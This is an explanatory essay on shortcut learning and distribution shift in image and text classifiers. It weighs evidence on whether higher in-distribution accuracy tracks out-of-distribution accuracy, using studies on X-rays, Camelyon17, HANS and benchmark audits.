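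Researchers have mostly looked for shortcuts they already suspected. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a more systematic way to find them in text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a true-or-false test that can run automatically on every text. Edited texts then help show whether a classifier depends on a given pattern. Because this search doesn't begin with a known failure, it could eventually give a fairer idea of how common shortcuts are.

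### How close accidental cues come to planted ones

| Data | How closely the cue followed the label in training | Where the largest failure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Perfectly, because each label had its own source | Unedited images from another dataset |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Strongly, with an AUC of 0.861 for the hospital alone | Unedited images from other hospitals |
| ImageNet cartons | Many cartons had the watermark | Images with an added watermark |
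| MNLI | 89% of the time, where all the words overlapped | Sentences made from templates |

Only the COVID-19 datasets fully recreated the perfect cue of the stacked images, and they did so simply by combining two convenient collections. DeGrave and colleagues point to similar combinations in CT scans for COVID-19 and in datasets for other diseases. Combining collections is probably most tempting when a condition is new or rare, because whoever collects the positive cases may have no matching negative ones. A random split into training and test data cannot reveal the problem, since both sets come from the same two sources.

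These cases are weaker evidence that simplicity bias caused the harm. None of the researchers measured the complexity of both the cue and the core feature, though the cues look simple. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap with a linear classifier on features learned from ordinary photographs, so a linear boundary was enough to pick up the shortcuts. The carton watermark usually appears in the same place, and networks respond to it regardless of its wording.

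A network can also rely on a cue because it predicts the label better than the intended feature does. In the COVID-19 data, the source of an X-ray always predicted its label correctly, while an X-ray of an infected patient may show no sign of the disease. Even a learner with no preference for simple features would have benefited from using the source, just as it would from using colour in Colored MNIST. For pneumonia, ranking patients by hospital gave a higher AUC on the pooled data than any network achieved within a single hospital.

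HANS provides the clearest evidence for simplicity bias itself. Checking for shared words is simpler than working out who paid whom, because it doesn't require word order. Grammar also predicted the label more reliably than shared words did, and other tests had shown that BERT could tell a subject from an object. BERT still followed the simpler, less accurate rule, probably because only 261 of nearly 400,000 examples contradicted it.

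## Why accuracy on familiar and shifted data tends to rise together

Premise 4 requires that later data break the correlation between a cue and the label. Researchers found the failures on X-rays, cartons and overlapping words by looking for them, so these examples don't show how often that happens. The main evidence against premise 4 comes from comparing many models. The models that are most accurate on familiar data usually keep their advantage on shifted data, but they should lose it if it came from cues that no longer predict the label.

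### Two accuracies for every model

Miller and colleagues followed the same three steps for each pair of datasets:

1. Train many models on samples from one distribution, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the random start and the amount of data.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy on new examples and its OOD accuracy on a second dataset.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

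They trained about 3,000 models, ranging from recent image networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on ordinary axes a trend has to bend as models approach that ceiling. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$. It turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A straight line on the new axes has the form

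$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

If the line has slope $a = 1$ and intercept $b = -0.5$, a model's OOD accuracy on the probit scale is its ID accuracy minus 0.5. An ID accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on that scale, so the OOD value is 0.78, or about 78% accuracy. An ID accuracy of 97.5% is 1.96, so the OOD value is 1.46, or about 93% accuracy. Both models lie below the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, but the model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, and it loses about 5 points instead of 12.

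The table shows how closely the models followed a line in some of the comparisons. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected later by nearly the same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
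| FMoW, satellite images labelled by land use | Images from later years, scored on the worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife results are more informative about premise 4 than the ImageNet-V2 result. ImageNet-V2 was made by repeating the original procedure, so it probably keeps most of the original cues, whereas moving to a new camera site should break any cue tied to the background. The wildlife fits are also the loosest in the table. Some of that scatter may come from the scoring, which gives every species equal weight even though many have ten or fewer test images.

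Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data moved its accuracy on familiar and shifted data along the same line. Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tested them on both the original test set and a later reproduction of it. The linear fit stayed at $R^2 = 0.99$. In Marty and colleagues' theory, a network can switch from a spurious feature to a core one once it has enough data, which should bend the line. The CIFAR-10 results showed no sign of such a switch, but the reproduced test set may have preserved the spurious features.

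### How far the pattern extends

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. It predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, nearly as well.

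They also introduced a measure of how far a model departs from the trend. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$, the model's effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Measured against the line in the worked example, a model with 90% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of about 2 points. Few real models did that well on the natural shifts between datasets. The best of the highly accurate models had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and had an effective robustness of between 1.1 and 2.1 points. Extra data didn't always help, since one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

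Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to artificial changes in images predicts robustness to natural ones. Across models, effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had only a 0.24 correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. These tests didn't involve planted cues, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model's behaviour on edited images predicts its behaviour on new photographs.

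The broadest survey is by Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared accuracy on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. A clean rising line appeared for only some of the pairs. The others showed one of three patterns:

- Models with almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different OOD accuracies.
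- All the models did badly on the OOD data, whatever their ID accuracy.
- The points formed a cloud with no clear trend.

However, Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose, a trade-off that could arise if more accurate models relied on spurious features. They suggest that such trade-offs may exist but are probably uncommon unless someone chose the test set to cause failures. ID accuracy also predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure available from the ID data alone, though accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted it even better.

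This evidence is broader than what Miller and colleagues had, but the count of 172 pairs makes it look stronger than it is. The pairs come from 36 datasets in ten tasks, and some of the shifts are between photographs and drawings, which may have little to do with shortcuts. All the networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which can reduce reliance on backgrounds.

Researchers report a similar pattern for language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) subtracts the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results on different out-of-distribution test sets, because that effect would otherwise account for most of the correlation between them.

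### Camelyon17 and other exceptions

Camelyon17 is a natural dataset where the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data does not hold. Its images are small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and a model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The training patches come from three of the hospitals. *WILDS* cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main difference between hospitals.

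Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation either, though strong random alterations to the training images reduced the spread. A recent example is the ordinary network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), which scored 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two hospitals.

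Part of the explanation may be that the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Its 455,954 patches come from only 50 slides, so thousands of patches come from the same piece of tissue. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, out-of-distribution accuracy became more variable, especially when the near-copies were in the test set.

On Camelyon17, a model that will work at a new hospital and one that will be useless there can have similar ID accuracy. For a hospital choosing between them, this is nearly as bad as if higher ID accuracy caused harm, which Camelyon17 doesn't show.

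*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports another exception, for shifts in provenance (the source of each example), the kind of confounding behind the pneumonia and COVID-19 failures. Across five training runs, ID worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly with OOD worst-group accuracy. With only five runs, a trend could be hard to detect, especially since runs that differ only in their random seed may have similar ID scores.

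### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a theory based on two classes of examples that form round clouds around opposite centres, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has a rescaled accuracy equal to the distance from a centre to its decision boundary, measured in units of the spread:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

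The distribution shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$. It also adds a displacement of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ to $\mu$, and the opposite displacement to $-\mu$. Substituting these changes gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

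The last fraction measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the displacement. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so this term is close to zero. Dropping it leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier.

The theory also predicts that adding noise will preserve the line if the noise varies across pixels in the same way as the images do, and disturb it otherwise. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found an $R^2$ of 0.44 with ordinary random noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

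In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) explain the trend using two conditions, without assuming bell curves. First, errors are nearly nested, so a stronger model gets right almost everything that a weaker model gets right. Second, the shift is mild, meaning it doesn't greatly change how common each pattern of right and wrong answers is.

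Both conditions roughly held for 66 ImageNet models. In 76% of model pairs, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 5% of images, and in every pair this happened on fewer than 9%. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the frequency of each relevant pattern fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, within a margin of less than one percentage point.

Suppose three perfectly nested models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. After a shift of that size, the middle model's OOD accuracy must lie within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the models made their errors independently, a shift of the same size could put it 16 points away. Nesting therefore explains much of why the accuracies stay close to a line. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified.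 This result also fits the nesting explanation.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a simple model in which two test sets contain the same easy and hard images in different proportions. If accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones, then accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on the other.

Mania and Sra leave open why models make such similar errors. The cause could be the training data, the kind of model, or a shared preference for simple features. If it is that preference, simplicity bias would help produce the linear trend in accuracy that people cite as evidence that the bias does little harm.

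### From a rising line to rare shortcuts

The usual inference is that few cues raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues dispute this, but it has some force. Models differ in how well they use the cues that predict the label in training. If many of those cues were unreliable, models that used them better would often do worse on shifted data, and at least one of Wenzel and colleagues' 172 comparisons should have shown OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose.

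When a shift resembles those where accuracy on in-distribution (ID) and shifted data follows a clear line, the ordinary model with the best ID accuracy is usually the best choice for the shifted data too.

The upward trend across models reflects only the differences between them. It shows that any extra accuracy better models lose to shortcuts on shifted data doesn't exceed what they gain from their other improvements. It doesn't show that shortcuts do little harm, because the two accuracies would still rise together if shortcuts lowered every model's accuracy on shifted data by the same amount.

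### A cost that every model pays

The Gaussian theory makes this gap easy to see. Its proof assumes that the displacement has nothing to do with what the classifiers learned. A broken shortcut is the opposite case, since the data change along a direction that the classifiers use. Suppose every classifier relies on the cue to the same degree $c$, so that the last fraction in the formula is $-c$ for all of them. Then

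$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - \frac{\beta c}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

The line has the same slope as before but is lower. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1 and $\beta c/\sigma$ is 0.5, this is the line from the worked example, where a model with 90% ID accuracy drops to 78% on shifted data. The shortcut causes the entire 12-point loss, but the line still slopes upward. It would slope downward only if reliance on the cue grew with ID accuracy fast enough to outweigh the other gains.

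Accuracy on familiar (ID) and shifted (OOD) data can also rise together when better models improve on every kind of image. Suppose the background fits the animal in 95% of ID photographs but only 50% of OOD ones.

| Model | Accuracy when the background fits | Accuracy when it misleads | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 78.0% | 60.0% |
| Medium | 90% | 55% | 88.3% | 72.5% |
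| Strong | 97% | 70% | 95.7% | 83.5% |
| Ignores the background | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

On probit axes, the first three models lie within about a point of a straight, rising line, although each loses 12 to 18 points because of the background. The last model would be about 15 points above that line. If ordinary training never produces such a model, the only sign of the loss in the plot is the line's distance from the diagonal. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet models behaved somewhat like the first three. The more accurate ones did better on random backgrounds but still lost accuracy on them.

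Mania and Sra's analysis has the same limitation. Their definition of a mild shift doesn't limit how much the share of images that all models get right, or all get wrong, can change, because such a change shifts every model's accuracy equally. If we replace a tenth of the test set, choosing only images that every model classified correctly, with images whose backgrounds fool every model, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% fall to 50%, 60% and 70%, and the three points still lie on a straight line.

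The networks Shah and colleagues trained on stacked images all scored near 100% before the shuffle and near 50% after it. On a plot of shifted against familiar accuracy, they would form a single cluster far below the diagonal, not a falling line. Total reliance on a planted cue therefore needn't produce a falling trend, so the absence of one in natural data can't rule out heavy reliance on natural cues.

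Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that a rising trend and a planted cue can coexist across many models. They trained networks on Colored MNIST and on satellite images selected so that the region predicted the label, then tested them on data where those correlations were weaker or absent. With little or no label noise, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. (The trend reversed when networks memorised many wrong labels.)

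### What the distance from the diagonal can tell

The harm from a shared bias may appear as distance below the diagonal, the line of equal accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and that distance can be large. Across Wenzel and colleagues' datasets, the best architecture had an average error of 10.1% on familiar data and 36.4% on shifted data. All of Taori and colleagues' 78 ordinary models fell below the diagonal on ImageNet-V2, whereas people do about equally well on the old and new images. Even the best-trained exceptions to the trend closed little of the gap. One lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 that the trend predicted.

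Shortcuts are only one possible cause of the drop in accuracy on shifted data. The new images may be blurrier, show stranger poses or contain objects that are hard for networks to classify for other reasons. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the drop to a larger share of confusing images in out-of-distribution test sets. Some of these images have a misleading cue, such as the sea behind something that isn't a ship, but others have features that fit several classes.

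Miller and colleagues separated some of these causes by taking networks trained only on ImageNet and testing them on CIFAR-10 and its reproduction without further training, so neither test set matched the training data more closely by design. These networks were still less accurate on the reproduction, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from learning patterns peculiar to the CIFAR-10 training data, and part from the new images being harder for current methods. Patterns peculiar to one dataset needn't be simple, however, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to simplicity bias.

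Some evidence also counts against the most extreme version of the shared-bias objection. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) builds on the finding that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer follows a line with the same slope and intercept. If the lost accuracy came mainly from a cue that led every model to the same wrong answer, agreement should stay high while accuracy fell. Networks that use only the digit, for instance, would still agree on almost every shuffled image. Where agreement falls along the same line as accuracy, the models must make different mistakes on many of the shifted images. They could still share a weaker reliance on the background that makes each model less certain, so that their other differences determine which images each one gets wrong.

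## When higher accuracy on familiar data means lower accuracy on shifted data

Accuracy on shifted data did not fall as accuracy on familiar data rose in any of Wenzel and colleagues' 172 comparisons. Critics reply that such a survey can easily miss the harm, because its models may be too alike to reveal a trade-off or its shifted data may leave the spurious features intact.

### A falling trend on Camelyon17

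In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which models with similar ID accuracy differ widely in accuracy at new hospitals. They took ten networks trained from different random seeds by the dataset's creators, froze every layer except the last (the head), and retrained the head from scratch. Ten seeds per network and training lengths of one to ten epochs gave 1,000 heads.

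For nearly every network, among heads trained for different numbers of epochs, those that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at a new one. The effect was small, since these heads differed by only a few percentage points on either measure.

To get more variety, the researchers also trained heads in sets of 24, with a penalty on heads that resembled each other. If $h$ stands for the frozen network's features and $g_i$ for the score that head $i$ gives its preferred class, the penalty is

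$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Each gradient shows how a head's score responds to small changes in the features. For a linear head, the gradient is the list of weights for that class, so the product is large when two heads weight the same features similarly. The penalty therefore pushes the 24 heads towards different features, even where this lowers ID accuracy somewhat.

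These heads covered a much wider range, and for several of the networks it became obvious that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell. For other networks the pattern was hard to see because even 24 diverse heads left large gaps in the plot.

The result shows that a better head for the new hospital existed and that ordinary training did not find it. It doesn't show how to find that head without data from the new hospital, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable method exists. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the task, since other researchers have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments by building in extra knowledge about the images.

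### How pooling models hides the trend

A survey that tests each network only once can miss a trend in which accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. The table uses invented numbers for three networks, each tested early and late in training.

| Network | ID and OOD accuracy after 1 epoch | ID and OOD accuracy after 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96.5% and 73% | 97.4% and 71% |
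| B | 96.4% and 82% | 97.5% and 80% |
| C | 96.6% and 89% | 97.5% and 87% |

During training, every network gains about one percentage point of ID accuracy and loses two points of OOD accuracy. A researcher who tests only the finished networks would miss this trade-off. The three networks have almost the same ID accuracy but OOD accuracies between 71% and 87%, so they form a vertical line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy.

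Teney and colleagues did the same with their real results. When they kept only the ordinary heads trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues reported. Testing more architectures may not help much, because different architectures often make similar errors.

Choosing models by their ID accuracy has the same effect. Spawrious, which introduced a synthetic dataset of dogs on changing backgrounds, reports no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, with every method at 98% to 99% ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that every method had been tuned for ID accuracy, so the plot could only show a narrow range of ID accuracy.

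This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that no trade-off exists. It matters less for estimating the harm of ordinary training, because most people train their models until ID accuracy stops improving. For the ordinary heads on Camelyon17, stopping training at a better time would have recovered only a point or two. The underlying network's random seed made a much larger difference.

### Five more datasets

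Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other datasets, which they chose without knowing what pattern to expect. They trained standard models without the diversity penalty, using ERM and several common alternatives, such as balancing the classes, and recorded accuracy on both familiar and shifted data after every epoch. They report inverse patterns "to different extent" on four of the five datasets.

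| Task | Shifted measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting abstracts of research papers into 172 subjects | Papers from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Pronounced when the whole model was trained, minimal when only the head was |
| Labelling yearbook portraits as male or female | Portraits from another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
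| Predicting whether patients will return to hospital | Records from another period | Mostly rising |

"Four of five" overstates the evidence. On the yearbook portraits, accuracy on familiar and shifted data mostly rose together. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shifted measure is worst-group accuracy, and some of the methods compared are designed to raise it by giving up accuracy on common groups. The correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds was also added artificially when the dataset was made.

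The research abstracts are the best natural example of this trade-off, though part of it could come from changes in how common each subject is. A method that adjusts for a different mix of subjects may well lose accuracy on the old mix and gain it on the new one, even without any spurious feature. But the trade-off also appeared between epochs of the same training run, which that explanation doesn't cover.

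It is also unclear whether simplicity bias causes these trade-offs. On CivilComments, the fine-tuned models usually reached their best ID and worst-group scores at different epochs. Teney and colleagues connect this with earlier reports that models gradually lose robustness during fine-tuning. Networks tend to learn simple features early, so if the harm comes late, the features responsible may be complex ones, like the watermarks that Marty and colleagues' networks memorised once they had enough data. Late training could also add weight to a simple feature the model had already learned. Both explanations remain possible because the experiments don't identify the features.

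Results from other researchers suggest the size of the shift matters. In a review of earlier papers, Teney and colleagues found that higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data in three benchmarks that test whether one sentence implies another, where the shifts are severe. They reported that both accuracies rose together for question answering, where the shifts were milder. They propose a rough ordering for plots of accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data, in which small shifts produce a rising line, larger ones a vertical or falling line, and extreme ones low accuracy on shifted data for every model.

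*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* does not estimate how often accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. A reply to reviewers in its supplement argues that showing this can happen is enough, because the paper is aimed at researchers who assume, without checking, that the two rise together.

### A trade-off in a linear model

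Teney and colleagues also prove that a trade-off can arise in linear regression. Their theorem allows any number of features, but the idea is visible with one core feature $x_c$ and one spurious feature $x_s$. The model has to predict a number $y$, where

$$y = x_c + \varepsilon, \qquad x_s = y + \alpha n.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $n$ are independent noise terms, each with variance 1. The core feature relates to $y$ the same way everywhere. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of $y$, and the amount of noise, $\alpha$, depends on where the data come from.

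Using the core feature alone gives an average squared error of 1 in every setting. A model trained on both features predicts $(1-b)x_c + b\,x_s$, with $b = 1/(1+\alpha_{\text{ID}}^2)$, and its error on data with noise level $\alpha$ is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2\alpha^2.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 in training, $b$ is 0.8 and the error on familiar data is 0.2. If $\alpha$ rises to 2 in the new data, the error rises to 2.6, much worse than if the model ignored the spurious feature. Using the feature and ignoring it give the same error when $\alpha^2 = 1 + 2\alpha_{\text{ID}}^2$. In this example, that happens at $\alpha \approx 1.22$, so the noise has to more than double before the feature does net harm.

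According to the theorem, adding each extra spurious feature also lowers the error on familiar data, and raises the error on shifted data if the feature's noise changes enough. Simplicity bias does not contribute to this, since both features are equally simple. The model uses the spurious one because it is informative in training, and networks use colour in Colored MNIST for the same reason.

### Label noise and irrelevant features

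Training on wrong labels can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. Because signal features can't account for a wrong label, the classifier can fit one only by putting weight on nuisance features that happen to set that example apart.

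On new data from the same distribution, these weights may do little damage, because the nuisance features vary at random and their effects partly cancel. But if a shift moves many nuisance features slightly, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, the small effects add up and can change the classifier's prediction.

Their theorem puts a lower limit on how often this happens. Suppose that the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $\gamma$ be the average amount by which the shift moves these features against their weights, $\sigma$ the randomness of the shift in each feature, and $C$ the highest score among examples that the classifier labels positive. If $k\tau\gamma$ is greater than $C$, each of those examples changes to negative with a probability of at least

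$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

The condition compares the total push from the shift, $k\tau\gamma$, with the largest score it has to overcome. For example, suppose every weight is 0.1 in size, the average push is 0.25, $\sigma$ is 1 and $C$ is 1. With 40 nuisance features, the total push only equals the largest score, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 features, at least 68% of the positive answers change, and with 200, at least 98%.

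More data can make this worse. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped. As the dataset grew, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell, whereas both rose when the labels were correct.

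In that simulation, each classifier was tested on a different shift, designed to move every nuisance feature against that classifier's own weight. A change of hospital or camera wouldn't be tailored to a classifier in this way. When the shift was nearly perpendicular to the weights instead, higher accuracy on familiar data again went with higher accuracy on shifted data. This fits Miller and colleagues' theory of random shifts. A harmful shift could still arise without anyone designing it if a shortcut feature no longer predicts the label as it did in training, because the data then move against weights that most models share.

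The experiments on satellite images are more realistic, though the training data were still contrived. Sanyal and colleagues made 90% of the training images follow a fixed pairing of region and label, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained about 400 networks. They tested the networks on ordinary images from a later period.

| Training data | Networks compared | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
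|---|---|---|
| Planted correlation, no label noise | Those that fit every training label | Rising |
| Planted correlation, label noise | Those that fit every training label | Falling |
| Planted correlation, label noise | Those that didn't fit every label | Rising, but weaker |
| No planted correlation, label noise | Not stated separately | Almost none |

In this experiment, higher accuracy on familiar data meant lower accuracy on shifted data only when the data had a planted correlation and a great deal of label noise, and the networks memorised the noise. Most curated datasets have far fewer wrong labels, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Qiao and Low (2024) also studied label noise in *Understanding Domain Generalization* and found no clear evidence that resistance to it improves performance in general.

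Simplicity bias could still contribute. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that when a network relies on an easy spurious feature, it treats the more complex core features as irrelevant. This would give the network more nuisance features to use in memorising wrong labels.

### Which shifts can reveal a spurious feature

Even a varied set of models won't show a falling line if the spurious feature still predicts the label in the test data. Salaudeen and colleagues base their argument on this point in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. A benchmark that doesn't meet them is "misspecified." Stanford HAI explains that models that use every correlation in the training data still do well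 on such a benchmark's shifted data.

A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition under which higher accuracy on familiar data means lower accuracy on shifted data. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse in the shifted data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there.

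An invented example shows how much lower is low enough. Suppose that a core and a spurious feature are equally strong in training, with independent noise of variance 1, and that each alone would allow 84.1% accuracy. The best classifier for the training data gives them equal weight. In the new data, the core feature is unchanged, while the spurious feature keeps a share $r$ of its strength (between −1 and 1) and has noise of variance $v$. On the probit scale, the classifier's accuracy is then $(1+r)/\sqrt{1+v}$, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature. Relying on the spurious feature lowers accuracy exactly when

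$$(1+r)^2 < 1+v.$$

If the noise stays the same, $r$ must fall below about 0.41. If the strength stays the same, the noise variance must more than triple.

| Strength the spurious feature keeps, with the same noise | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using the core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 41% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −100% (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

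In the second row, the classifier's accuracy drops 3.6 points because the spurious feature has weakened, but it is still more accurate than a classifier that ignores the feature. Relying on the spurious feature would therefore improve accuracy on a benchmark with this shift, which would make it a poor test of methods meant to remove that reliance.

A single training set can determine whether a benchmark reveals the problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that on Colored MNIST, a large gap between worst-case and median accuracy remained after adding another training set in which colour had its usual relation to the label, but the gap was much smaller when the added set reversed that relation.

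Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on shifted data. They judged these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and only a few datasets passed. According to Stanford HAI, they also examined CivilComments and concluded that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well as images. To build more suitable datasets, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can change correlations without a researcher planting or removing anything.

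They also advise researchers to prefer benchmarks that lack accuracy on the line. This is a useful filter, but a benchmark can lack the line without testing spurious features. Even if no spurious correlation changes, the points can scatter because labels are noisy, the shift is so severe that every model fails, or thousands of test images come from a few slides, as in Camelyon17.

Spurious features may still have done harm when accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on familiar data, because a cue that every model uses can leave that trend intact. The version of Sanyal and colleagues' satellite dataset without label noise shows this rising trend despite its planted correlation, so it would look misspecified if judged by the trend alone.

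### Is the argument circular?

Both sides of this dispute accept that, on most standard benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data. One side takes this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, while Salaudeen and colleagues call the apparent lack of harm an artifact of the benchmarks.

That second reading risks becoming circular. If researchers exclude every benchmark that shows no harm as misspecified, only benchmarks that show harm will remain, and no result could count against the view that harm is common. A benchmark without a harmful shift can't measure how well a method copes with one. But if the benchmark is typical of the data that people use models on, the lack of a harmful shift suggests that such shifts are unusual.

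That inference fails because the benchmarks aren't a fair sample of real use. Researchers choose datasets for their convenience, their labels or an interesting kind of shift. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) separates diversity shift, where the new data contain unfamiliar features, from correlation shift, where familiar features relate to the label differently. Much of the earlier research used datasets dominated by diversity shift, which provide little evidence of how often the relationship between features and labels changes.

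Across 36 datasets, Wenzel and colleagues found no trend of accuracy on shifted data falling as accuracy on familiar data rose. Even if those datasets had been a random sample of real tasks and none had contained a harmful shift, the true share of tasks with such shifts could still be as high as 8%, since a sample of 36 would miss them all about 5% of the time ($0.92^{36} \approx 0.05$). Teney and colleagues also later found falling trends in one of the 36 datasets, Camelyon17.

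Salaudeen and colleagues would probably reply that they were not trying to estimate how often spurious correlations break. A benchmark for robustness to them has to include one that breaks, just as a crash test has to include a crash, however rarely cars crash. In Stanford HAI's article, Salaudeen mentions "some critical situations" in which models need more robustness, and the main example is a model that misses collapsed lungs because it relies on chest tubes. A failure like this can justify a dedicated test even if it is rare.

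This is a good defence of the recommendation to build different benchmarks. It doesn't justify calling the lack of harm on existing benchmarks an artifact, if that means the harm is common in practice. To show that it is common, researchers would need evidence about the shifts models encounter in use.

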